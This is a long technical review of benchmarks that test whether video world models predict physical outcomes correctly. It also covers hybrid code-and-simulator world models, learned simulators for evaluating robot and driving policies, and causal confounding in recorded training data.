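Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that doesn't use the offset will do no better on average. Any preference for one side lowers the score. A result below 25% can mean that the model favours one outcome whatever the picture shows, or that it predicts the reverse of what the physics implies. The number of swapped pairs distinguishes these cases.

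### FlipTest's minimal pairs

FlipTest has 1,680 starting frames: 600 in minimal pairs, 600 in control groups and 480 in sweeps across a boundary. The 300 pairs cover 10 simulated tasks and 15 real-world ones, such as a ball on the mouth of a pipe, a seesaw with two cubes, or a ring that may land on a post. In the simulated desk task, the centre of mass of a 20-centimetre cube is between 0.8 and 4.5 centimetres inside the edge in one frame and equally far beyond it in the other. The camera and colours stay the same. Luo and colleagues ran the simulator on every frame to confirm the outcome.

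A video model receives the frame and a prompt that names both possible outcomes. The cube prompt also states that the outcome depends on how far the cube overhangs. The model generates one video, and two VLMs, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, classify the outcome it shows without access to the correct answer. A frame counts as correct only if both classifications match the true outcome.

The best of the 11 models, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Three other models also reached 5.3% on the simulated pairs, and none did better. The lowest average was 5.7%. These are the results for all 11 models together, with 1,650 attempts on each kind of scene:

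| Result | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both frames | 857 | 912 |
| Outcomes swapped | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear video, or the VLMs disagreed | 691 | 376 |

Pairs in the last row count as failures, which partly explains the low score on simulated pairs. Excluding them, the models solved about 6% of simulated pairs and 24% of real ones, and showed the same outcome for both frames in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of real ones.

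Scores far below chance are a sign that the models are insensitive to the margin. Models that had learned the physics backwards would have swapped most pairs, but swaps are rare. On simulated scenes, swaps are nearly as common as correct pairs, as expected from models that ignore the margin and strongly favour one outcome. A model that showed one outcome 95% of the time, regardless of the margin, would solve about 5% of pairs and swap another 5%.

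In real scenes, by contrast, correct pairs outnumber swapped ones by more than five to one, so the models must be using something in the picture, even though only two of them scored above 25%. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar cues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post. The scores for individual tasks fit this. When the task was to predict whether a cup held by hand above another would nest inside it, the models solved 52.7% of pairs on average. They solved 4.5% when an object was at the edge of a desk, and no model solved any simulated pair with the cube. In some real tasks the difference is also easy to see, as between a brush loaded with paint and a clean one.

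Larger and more specialised models did little better. In Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for robots and vehicles, Cosmos-Predict2.5 averaged 10.3%, Cosmos3-Nano 10.7% and the much larger Cosmos3-Super 13.7%. A version of Wan2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning scored 14.0%, the same as the original. Two models built for robotics scored 8.0% and 6.3%. With 300 pairs per model, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so scale may help a little, but the results give no evidence that it helps a lot.

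### Whether predictions change in the right places

Level 2 of FlipTest adds controls, in groups of four frames with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. For the ball, these could be −3, −1, +1 and +3 millimetres, and only the middle step should change the outcome. The score is

selective sensitivity = flip rate across the boundary − flip rate on one side

where the second rate is the average for the two outer steps. A perfect model scores 1. A model that never changes its prediction scores 0, and so does one that changes it at random, because it flips equally often on all three steps.

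The 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Their predictions changed about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words from the same frames, changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the harmless ones, for a score of +0.46. The frames evidently contain enough information for a much higher score than the video models achieved.

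A model might still represent the boundary but put it in the wrong place. Level 3 tests for this with 30 frames per scene, spread across the boundary, in four simulated tasks with four scenes each. The share of videos in which the event happens should jump from 0 to 1 at m = 0. A misplaced boundary would shift the jump, and an imprecise estimate of the margin would turn it into a slope. When Luo and colleagues ran three of the video models and an image generator on these sweeps, the curves were flat, even at the far ends, where the answer is obvious. The event was at most 6 percentage points more common on the correct side, and each model tended to produce the same outcome for a given task, regardless of the margin.

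### What-If World and changes of wording

Cai and colleagues test whether a video model reproduces differences in outcome, such as a car stopping sooner when its driver brakes hard instead of gently. They took frames from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, and DROID, a set of robot-arm recordings, and wrote 319 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a grey van drives beside the camera car at the same speed, and the camera car accelerates aggressively in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Both prompts omit which vehicle ends up ahead.

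The pairs vary six things: the strength of an action, its position, its timing, the friction of a surface, the material or weather, and the obstacles in the way. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches both videos and answers yes-or-no questions on four points:

- adherence: whether the two actions differ as the prompts require
- physics: whether the videos start alike and then separate in a physically correct way
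- environment: whether the background stays the same in both
- outcome: whether the final states differ in the right direction

The paired score is the average of the four pass rates. Cai and colleagues also score each video alone on the first three points.

| Model | Single-video score | Paired score | Outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
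| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

A model that produced the same flawless video for both prompts would get a paired score of 25%, because it would pass on environment every time but fail on adherence, physics and outcome. The four open-weight models average only slightly more, at 27.8%. The outcome column better shows whether the future changed correctly, and even the best model fails on it more than half the time.

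Most pairs failed because the future changed too little. In 90% of the pairs that failed on physics, the two videos followed the same trajectory. One model drew snow on the road when the prompt mentioned ice, but the car stopped in the same distance as on dry asphalt. In another test, a gripper picked up a marker even though it had closed before reaching it. About 10% of the failed outcomes changed in the wrong direction. For example, a car moved closer to the taxi ahead when it should have been braking.

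Scores also depended heavily on how visible the change was. On average, the models got the outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that varied the strength of an action, but in only 14.2% of pairs that varied friction. They got it right in 75.4% of pairs that varied the degree of acceleration and 7.4% of pairs that compared objects of different mass. Cai and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to visual prominence than to physics. Grok Imagine's results on two similar tasks are consistent with this. It got 83% of outcomes right when the car should accelerate and none when it should brake, although each figure comes from only 18 scenes.

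Single-video scores hide some of these failures, as Cai and colleagues argue, but their data suggest that the share is fairly small. Among the 314 cases in which both videos passed every single-video check, including whether each followed its prompt, the outcome was wrong in only 8.3%. Most of the failures therefore involve at least one video that was already faulty on its own, often because the prompted action never happened. The 8.3% still matters to a planner, because the single-video checks would give no warning that the two futures should have differed.

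### CRONOS and changes that should not matter

A model's predictions also need to stay steady when only the view changes. Begiristain and colleagues used the Unreal game engine to render three events: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. They rendered each event with every combination of five scenes, five objects, three colours or textures and four camera angles, except that the third event has only one angle. Each combination has three reference videos with different values of a hidden property, such as mass or friction, for a total of 2,025 videos. A generated video has to match only one of the three, so a model isn't penalised for a video that implies a different but reasonable mass.

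Five measures cover background stability, motion, the object's appearance, its shape, and physical plausibility, which a VLM judges by answering ten questions. A video succeeds if it passes a threshold on all five and no object vanishes. MiniMax-H3 had the highest success rate, 36%. Cosmos3-Super reached 19% from one starting frame and 30% from five, which show how fast the object is moving. Given five frames, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version (14% against 23%).

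To measure the effect of a change, CRONOS compares videos that differ in one respect only, such as the colour of the ball:

sensitivity = average of (quality difference between versions / quality difference between random seeds)

For example, suppose the motion scores for a red, a blue and a green ball are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The three pairwise differences average 0.13. If repeating the same input with a new random seed typically changes the score by 0.1, the sensitivity is 1.3. A value above 1 means the change affects quality more than chance does.

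Changes of colour or texture mattered least, and only MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5 reached 1 on them. Changes of camera angle mattered much more. For every model, they altered the quality of the collision videos more than a new random seed did, although the collision itself was identical. MiniMax-H3 was among the steadiest models when the colour changed but was very sensitive to the angle and the scene. Begiristain and colleagues take this as a sign that it represents the world in terms of pixels.

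As they point out, sensitivity measures whether the quality stays the same, not whether the predictions do. A model that froze every scene could get a low sensitivity because its videos would be equally bad each time. The measure can also overstate the effect of a change, because the formula divides every model's differences by the same average seed effect. A model whose videos vary unusually widely between seeds may score above 1 even for changes it ignores. This could partly explain why the models with the lowest success rates also have the highest sensitivities.

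### Why the results differ so much

The best scores on the three benchmarks are 18.3%, 51.7% and 36%, but they answer different questions.

| | FlipTest | What-If World | CRONOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A detail in the picture | A phrase in the prompt | Camera, scene, object or colour |
| Typical size | Often a few millimetres or centimetres | Gentle or hard braking | A different room or angle |
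| What the prompt says about the outcome | Names both possibilities | Nothing | States what happens |
| What counts as correct | The right outcome for both frames | A difference in the expected direction | A good match to any of three references |

A prompt such as "maximum-effort rapid launch" nearly describes the video the model should make. In FlipTest, the model has to find the deciding detail in the picture itself. When the prompt in *What-If World* changes something that is hard to see, such as friction, the outcome scores fall towards FlipTest's level. In CRONOS, the prompt already says that the object falls off the edge and hits the ground, so the models mostly fail by drawing a known event incorrectly. That may be why MiniMax-H3 leads on CRONOS but solves only 14.3% of FlipTest's pairs.

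The kind of change also determines which mistakes a benchmark can find. FlipTest and *What-If World* mostly catch models whose predicted futures change too little, while CRONOS catches models whose predicted futures change too much. Only FlipTest's control groups test for both mistakes.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, test whether a video model changes the movements that should change and preserves the others in the same scene. They simulated chains of events, such as one falling object that sets off another, and then removed, moved or resized one object or changed its mass. They reran the simulator after each change to find which movements should disappear, begin or stay. On 225 such pairs, nine open video models did badly at producing the changed movements, and their overlap with the movements that should have stayed was at most about 0.25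 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. This low overlap is weaker evidence of poor selectivity than it seems, because a model can't preserve a movement it never got right, and even in the unchanged scenes the best model's overlap with the correct movements was only 0.31.

### One video per input

FlipTest and *What-If World* generate one video for each input, while CRONOS uses three random seeds. A single video can't show whether a model sends a particular ball right 60% or 95% of the time, which makes the result for any one pair weak evidence. Averages over hundreds of frames are still reliable, so sampling noise does not explain the flat curves in FlipTest.

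Chance also makes it hard to tell why two videos differ, because a generator starts from random noise and two runs on the same picture can end differently. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes using the same noise in both branches of a pair, so that only the changed action can cause a difference. The paper describes the method and its measures but does not yet report experiments.

### Errors by the VLM judges

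The two judges in FlipTest gave the same answer for 85.8% of videos, and one of them agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 600. Luo and colleagues argue that such errors affect decisive and harmless steps alike, so they can't create a false difference between the two. That is correct, but the errors can hide a real difference. In the worst case, where every disagreement with the human label reverses the outcome, a perfect model would appear to flip on 67% of decisive steps and 33% of harmless ones, reducing its selective sensitivity from 1 to about 0.34. The best video model scored only 0.07, so none of the models can be strongly selective, though a few might be slightly selective.

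The judge in *What-If World* agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%). But it is given both prompts, and its questions mention the expected difference, such as whether the second car stops in a shorter distance. This may make it more likely to report that difference when it isn't there. FlipTest doesn't give its judges this information.

### Edited and synthetic pictures

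Of the 300 real-world frames in FlipTest, only 59 come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, and their outcome labels follow from how the researchers made them. These labels are usually reliable, since a book that lies mostly beyond the edge of a desk will fall. But an edit may leave traces that a model reacts to, and the score of 31.3% is weaker evidence about filmed scenes than the word "real" suggests. *What-If World* has a similar problem when it changes the surroundings. A picture of a sunny road contradicts a prompt about ice, so Cai and colleagues edited the picture to match. As a result, the two videos no longer start from the same frame.

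CRONOS is synthetic apart from a small check with filmed objects. MiniMax-H3 did much worse on the filmed scenes, where its success rate was 16%, compared with 36% on rendered ones, and its physical plausibility score was 0.58, compared with 0.91. Begiristain and colleagues still consider the gap between rendered and filmed scenes small, because the models fail in similar ways on both.

### Reasonable doubt near the boundary

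Uncertain predictions may be justified when the margin is tiny. On the shaking board, balls at +1 and −1 go to the expected side only 69% of the time. A model that reproduced these odds exactly would solve only 48% of pairs with one video per frame, and its selective sensitivity at −3, −1, +1 and +3 would be about 0.24. FlipTest's simulated scenes have no such randomness, but tiny margins still leave the outcome uncertain for a model that estimates the offset imprecisely.

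This kind of uncertainty can't explain the results. If a model is uncertain but favours the correct outcome on both frames, it will score above 25%, and its curve will still rise towards the ends of a sweep.

Hidden properties are a better excuse for failing some pairs. Whether a block slides down a slope depends on friction, which the picture doesn't show. Luo and colleagues set the friction coefficient to 0.5, so the block slides at tilts above 26.6 degrees. A model that assumed a much rougher surface would keep every block still and solve no pairs, even if it got the physics right. The same problem affects the chain that hangs over an edge. It doesn't affect the cube at the desk edge, because the cube's position alone decides whether it falls, and this was the task on which no model solved any simulated pair.

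### Comparing futures when nobody knows the right one

A tester who doesn't know the friction can still check whether several predictions imply the same value. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) points out that a model's predicted futures for different actions can each look plausible but imply different friction or mass.

A block pushed across a floor at speed v slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

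where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose a model shows the block sliding 0.1 metres after a push at 1 metre per second, and 1 metre after a push at 2 metres per second. The first video implies a μ of about 0.5 and the second a μ of about 0.2. Both are ordinary values for a floor, but it can't be the same floor. With the friction of the first video, the faster block should have stopped after 0.4 metres.

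This evaluation checks whether a single set of physical properties could explain all the futures that a model generates from one scene. It doesn't require a recording of the true outcome, so it could also work for a robot's camera image of an unfamiliar table. However, a model that consistently used the wrong friction would pass, and the error would show only when the robot pushed a block on the table.

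## Where video models lose the deciding information

To predict the ball and the wedge correctly, a video model has to read the offset from the picture, work out which side the ball will go to, and draw it going there. If the ball ends up on the wrong side, any of these three stages could have failed. Luo and colleagues tried to find out which by running FlipTest on systems that skip a stage or carry it out explicitly. They took the three-stage division from Visual De-animation, a 2017 system that identified the objects in a picture, moved them with a physics engine and drew the result with a graphics engine.

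### Systems that don't have to draw

A VLM that answers in words does not have to draw the outcome. On the control groups, Gemini 3.6 Flash was far more selective than any video model. The sweeps gave a similar result. Gemini 4 Argon predicted the event 62 percentage points more often on the side where it happens than on the side where it doesn't, while the difference was at most 6 points for the video and image generators. So a learned network can extract much of the deciding information from the frame without explicit measurement.

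Luo and colleagues then tested Gemini 4 Argon on the same frames in three set-ups. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, it worked as a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, and measured the frames with image-processing code before answering. In the third, it also rebuilt the scene in the physics engine MuJoCo and ran the simulation.

| Set-up | Real pairs solved | Sweep frames correct |
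|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Measurement | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Measurement and simulation | over 91% | 98.1% |

The best video model solved 31.3% of the real pairs.

Most of the wrong direct answers came near the boundary. Accuracy was only 38% at the sweep steps next to it and did not pass 90% until eleven steps away. Within a task, the errors mostly went in one direction. For example, Gemini classified 42 resting blocks as sliding and 25 collapsing towers as stable.

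Measurement removed nearly all of these errors. The measuring agent got three sweep frames wrong, all showing seesaws that almost balanced. It did worst when the deciding quantity was three-dimensional and hard to measure from one view, solving only 60% of the pairs with a propped-up stack of books. The agent had about ten minutes per frame, so longer reasoning may account for some of its six-point gain on real pairs.

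The physics engine added almost nothing to the third agent's performance. The agent had to write down an answer before running its simulation, and the simulation changed that answer in 4 of 761 scenes, improving three answers and worsening one.

### Telling the video model what happens

To test whether the models could render the correct outcome without having to predict it, Luo and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state the true outcome instead of naming both possibilities. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's pair accuracy rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, the highest of any model, and every other model improved too. Only one VLM judged these videos, whereas two had to agree on the original ones, but this difference explains little of the gain. On real pairs, using one judge would have raised Gemini's original score only from 31.3% to 34.7%, while its score with the outcome stated was 86.7%.

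Stating the outcome in the prompt removed about two thirds of this model's failures. The rest remained even though the model only had to draw what the prompt described. Drawing was harder in the simulated scenes, where the score with the outcome stated was 60.7%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state. The experiment supports a broader conclusion, that they fail mainly at inferring the outcome, because a model given the outcome in the prompt needs neither to read the state nor to work out what follows from it. A video model might register how far a box overhangs and then not use that information. Replacing the outcome in the prompt with a measurement, for example that the box's centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, would distinguish a failure to read the state from a failure to use it. Stating the wrong outcome would be another useful control.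 A model that then drew a well-supported box falling off the desk would be following the text and ignoring the picture.

### Scenes where the dynamics are hard

FlipTest's physics is simple by design. Once you know the overhang, you can work out whether the box falls with a single comparison, and a formula gives the exact threshold for nine of the ten simulated tasks. Unsurprisingly, a physics engine added little here, but that is little evidence about how much one would help in scenes where objects interact repeatedly.

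Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, studied such scenes with CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of simple objects sliding and colliding. Its counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects. When Gemini 3 Flash received the objects' measured shapes and paths, it answered 9.73% of these questions correctly, no better than guessing. When it could also rebuild the scene in a physics engine and run it with the object removed, it answered 70.81% correctly.

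*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system with and without running its simulation. Without it, the system predicted what would come next just as well (61% against 60%), but its accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 72% to 16%. A predictor can often continue a motion that is already visible, but when an intervention removes an object, the video doesn't show the collisions that would follow.

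A stronger VLM needs less help from a simulator. GPT-5.5 answered 51% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions from eight still frames, without a simulator. On ContPhy, a benchmark that includes fluids and other deformable materials, it scored 69.5% on counterfactual questions, against 63.0% for the simulating agent of Zeng and colleagues.

Older VLMs were much weaker at predicting physical outcomes. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) asked 11 of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose the correct next state from four options. The best model averaged 47.5%. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored between 78% and 100% on the individual tasks. Gao and colleagues then considered only the scenes whose present state the models had described correctly. For four of the VLMs, accuracy on sliding and falling objects rose by at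 most 3.6 percentage points, and accuracy on collisions fell slightly. Those models are obsolete, but they predicted the dynamics poorly even when they had read the state correctly. FlipTest can't rule out the same weakness in video models.

### Simulators with an explicit state

Since agents can find the outcome and video models can often draw it, Luo and colleagues propose that a program or physics engine hold the state and compute what happens, while a video model only draws the result. They didn't run this combination, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The measuring agent is right on 93.3% of real pairs and the best video model draws 86.7% of stated outcomes correctly, so the two together should solve about 81% if their errors are independent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that code also gives exactly the same result every time, and that people can inspect it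 and test it separately from the language model that wrote it.

Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, describe a prototype for game-like worlds, which works in four steps:

1. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the program that defines the world, starting from existing game code for controls and collisions. In the full design, it would also make the rare, complicated decisions, such as what becomes of a city after a player kills its ruler.
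2. The program makes the frequent, simple updates, such as moving the characters and checking whether an attack hits.
3. A basic renderer turns the state into a "proxy video", a low-resolution film in which coarse shapes show where everything is and how the camera moves.
4. The video model MiniMax-H3, fine-tuned on 5.6 hours of gameplay with matching proxy videos, turns the proxy and a text description into a detailed video.

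If s is the program's state, a the action and v the visual state, which holds the appearance of the scene, the design is

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

v_{t+1} ~ G(v_t, s_{t+1})

where T is the program and G the video model. The first equation doesn't contain v, so a badly drawn frame can't change what happens next, although the appearance can still drift. Events can also continue off-screen, because the program keeps running whether or not the camera is watching.

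Chen and colleagues report that the videos closely follow the positions, movements and camera paths in the proxy. They support this with example videos but give no measured error rates. The proxy is deliberately coarse and leaves fine motion and physical contact to the video model. If the program doesn't represent how far a box overhangs a table, the video model still determines whether the box falls.

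The prototype invents its worlds, so it never has to infer the state of a real scene. The agent in *Asking the World* infers that state from video, though it answers questions instead of generating videos. It finds and tracks the objects and decides whether to treat each as rigid, soft or fluid. To estimate unknowns such as friction, it simulates many possible values, keeps those whose motion best matches the video, and searches again near them. It can then remove an object and rerun the simulation. It answered 80.8% of all CLEVRER questions correctly, while the VLM it uses answered 34.3% on its own. On 60 filmed scenes of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars, it scored 71.7%, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.5.

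Other groups combine these parts differently. In *BWM-Forge* (2026), a coding agent writes scenes and movements for the 3D program Blender, and the video model Seedance adds visual detail. The paper also describes Code as Worlds, which proposes a mechanism to explain a video, writes that mechanism as a program, and revises the program where its simulation differs from the video. *Coding Agent Is Good As World Simulator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents write physics simulations because video models don't enforce physical constraints, which leads to unstable contacts and distorted shapes.

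### What an explicit state costs

Both of FlipTest's coding agents typically took about ten minutes per frame, which is far too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving ball. The simulating agent spent 57% of its time measuring the picture, 17% building the scene and 9% running it, so the physics engine isn't the main reason for the delay. Reusing a reconstruction spreads the work over multiple questions. PhysMind builds one world per video and answers every question from it, at about 1.7 cents per question in language-model fees.

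Some objects are hard to describe in code. The simulating agent in FlipTest judged 19 of 780 scenes impossible to simulate because they contained liquids, gels or deformable objects, though it answered 18 of them correctly by reasoning. When the agent in *Code World Model* can't build a recognisable shape from simple parts, it uses a plain box and leaves the rest to the text description. The box gives the object's position but not where it would touch its neighbours. *Cinematize from Unreal* (2026), which describes a related system built on a game engine, acknowledges that its boxes only approximate which objects support which. PhysMind's physics covers only rigid objects that fly freely or slide in straight lines between collisions.

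The reconstructed scene can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 117 of PhysMind's wrong answers and traced 92% of them to errors in building the simulated world, such as a mistimed collision or two objects merged into one. In FlipTest, the simulating agent reconstructed a stack of books leaning on a prop as a free-standing stack. The simulated stack stayed up, as a free-standing stack should, but the real one would have fallen.

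Hidden properties such as mass and friction are particularly difficult for video models. In the Physion++ benchmark, models predict whether two objects will touch, which requires inferring such properties from earlier motion. PhysMind scored 59.6%, close to GPT-5.5's 58.1% and to the 50% expected from guessing.

Maintaining a simulator can also distract an agent from its task. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested this on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 58.85 when it kept its world model as text and 51.16 when it had to maintain one as a program. At a higher reasoning effort, the scores were closer, at 72.51 with text and 69.70 with a program. The model could still write and run short scripts in the text condition, so this is evidence against requiring a complete simulator, not against using code.

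### The case for video models alone

The main argument for end-to-end video models is that they can improve without anyone writing new rules. A conventional simulator covers only the objects and materials its builders have described, while a video model can learn about others from more video. Chen and colleagues make this argument for using a video model to draw the world, and they accept that a sufficiently capable one could in theory learn to run it too. They expect the proxy to become sparser, and in some situations unnecessary, as video models become easier to control. However, they doubt that models can learn efficiently from video alone, because it shows outcomes without the rules behind them and doesn't record what happens off-screen.

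Some evidence supports the optimists. The video models fine-tuned on swinging lamps learned some pendulum physics without being rewarded for it. Gemini 4 Argon's direct answers in FlipTest also came from a learned network with no simulator, so reading the state doesn't require an explicit program. But Gemini is a VLM, which learns from text as well as pictures, so its success doesn't show that training on video prediction would be enough. In FlipTest, larger video models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

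*Agentic World Action Models* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of AW-0, a robot control system that predicts future video, robot movements and a short program together. In one version, the predicted movements drove the robot directly; the other could also execute the programs. In simulated scenes that looked like the training data, direct control succeeded in 80.8% of attempts and the version with programs in 63.1%. When the lighting, textures and surrounding objects changed, the version with programs did better, succeeding in 29.2% of attempts compared with 20.6% for direct control. The two versions learned from different demonstrations, so the programs may not be the only cause of the difference.

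Luo and colleagues suggest two ways to improve video models without adding a simulator, but leave both to future work. Before predicting whether a ball will fit through an opening, for example, the model would see a slightly smaller ball pass through another opening and a slightly larger one get stuck. Minimal pairs could also serve as training data, to teach the model to distinguish nearly identical states that lead to different outcomes.

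## Learned simulators for testing robot and driving policies

Testing a robot policy on hardware is slow because someone has to watch the robot and reset the objects after every attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. A world model could replace much of this work if the policies that do well in it also do well on the robot.

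The test is closed-loop and starts from a real camera picture:

1. The policy receives the picture and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the basket", and outputs its next movements.
2. The world model receives these movements and generates the frames that follow.
3. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated frames, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.
4. A person or a VLM watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

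The policy's predicted success rate is the share of successes over many starts, so it also depends on the judge's errors. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o as the judge and checked it on videos with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of successes in one set of simulated tasks but only 81% on a real robot. At 81%, a true success rate of 60% would be measured as 49%, even if the judge never mistook a failure for a success. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts on each video, which reduces random mistakes but not those the VLM makes every time.

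### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare predicted and real success rates in several ways. The Pearson correlation r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the right order. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes account of how much each wrong order matters. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, then for n policies

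MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · [i and j in the wrong order]

where the bracket is 1 if the simulator reverses the two policies and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Here are four invented policies in two invented simulators:

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Policy C | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| Policy D | 20% | 10% | 25% |
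| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average error in success rate | | 26 points | 6 points |

Simulator Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10. That difference counts once for each policy, so the MMRV is 0.20/4 = 0.05. Simulator X scores perfectly on agreement even though it halves every success rate. It would be better than Simulator Y for picking the best of the four policies, but much worse for deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to use.

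### Why a ranking can survive large errors

Let p be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the simulator turns a share f of real successes into failures, for example because an object vanishes from the gripper, and a share h of real failures into successes. Then

predicted rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h = h + (1 − f − h)p

If f and h are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, this is a rising straight line, and the simulator ranks the policies correctly however large the errors are. Simulator X has f = ½ and h = 0.

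The ranking can fail when f and h differ between policies, and the usual training data make this likely. Robot recordings are mostly demonstrations by skilled operators, so a gripper that closes near a cup almost always lifts it. If a weak policy closes the gripper two centimetres to one side, the model may still show the cup being lifted.

Quevedo and colleagues measured this optimism, using the physics simulator LIBERO in place of reality. They tested a policy called OpenVLA, whose attempts were part of the world model's training data, and then made the policy worse by adding random noise to its actions.

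| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "spatial" tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, "object" tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, "goal" tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated the success rate of the familiar, original policy and greatly overestimated those of the noisy versions. It ranked the three noisy versions correctly relative to each other, but not relative to the original, although Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves the relative ranking of policies. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO but 42% in the world model, where the version with the least noise succeeds 50% of the time. The gap between 42% and 50%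 is within the margin of error, but the world model still failed to separate a policy that succeeds in two thirds of LIBERO attempts from one that succeeds in a tenth.

The formula suggests why. The noisiest policy never succeeded in reality, so its h is 0.12. The least noisy policy's h must be at least 0.45. The world model apparently turns near misses into successes much more often than it does wild movements.

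A later version of this work is called WorldGym, and PaperNotes' summary of it, *WorldGym*, gives a correlation of 0.78 with success rates on real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with three policies, 17 tasks and five world models. It calculates the correlation across the 17 tasks for each policy, and across all 51 combinations of policy and task. Neither figure directly measures whether a simulator reproduces differences between policies. Some tasks are much harder than others, and a simulator that reproduces only the differences in difficulty could get a high correlation on both.

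### What recorded actions teach about braking

A learned simulator can overestimate how well a policy performs because its training data lacks failures. Even with plentiful data, it can learn the wrong response to an action, as in the example of the cup that an operator always placed on the correct side.

Suppose that in 10% of recorded drives a stationary car is waiting around a bend, where the driver notices it before the camera shows it. Drivers brake in 90% of these cases and change lane in the rest. With a clear road, they brake 1% of the time. In the recordings, then,

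P(car | brake) = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 91%

P(car | no brake) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.891) ≈ 1%

A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will usually add a car when a policy brakes before the bend. Braking doesn't put cars on the road, so the correct figure is P(car | do(brake)) = 10%. A policy that brakes for no reason will look prudent in this simulator because an obstacle nearly always appears. The error is more dangerous for a policy that never brakes, which will meet a stationary car in 1% of simulated drives instead of 10%, so the simulator will understate its crash risk about ninefold.

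Recording more failures doesn't necessarily help. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that even with such data, current designs treat actions as "passive conditions rather than causal drivers". The paper's model, dWorldEval, processes images, instructions and actions in one sequence. This may strengthen the effect of actions on the prediction, but it can't remove the confounding, because a model that relies more on the brake signal will reproduce the 91% more faithfully. As with the cup, the remedy is to record what the driver saw or to randomise some of the braking.

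### When robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof infers an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose a robot bets on which side a ball will come out, and the ball goes right with an unknown probability p. We force the ball to the left in a share q of runs and tell the robot what q is. A robot that bets well will switch from right to left when (1 − q)p = ½, so if it switches at q = 0.2, p must be 0.625. Richens and Everitt apply this method to all the variables that affect the agent's reward to recover which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent's choices get closer to optimal.

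The theorem holds for almost all environments of the kind it covers, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must do well after every intervention in a very large family, and it must know which intervention has taken place. The best decision must not be the same in every case. The decision must also affect the reward directly, without changing anything else that affects the reward. A bet on the ball meets this last condition, but braking doesn't, because it changes the car's position.

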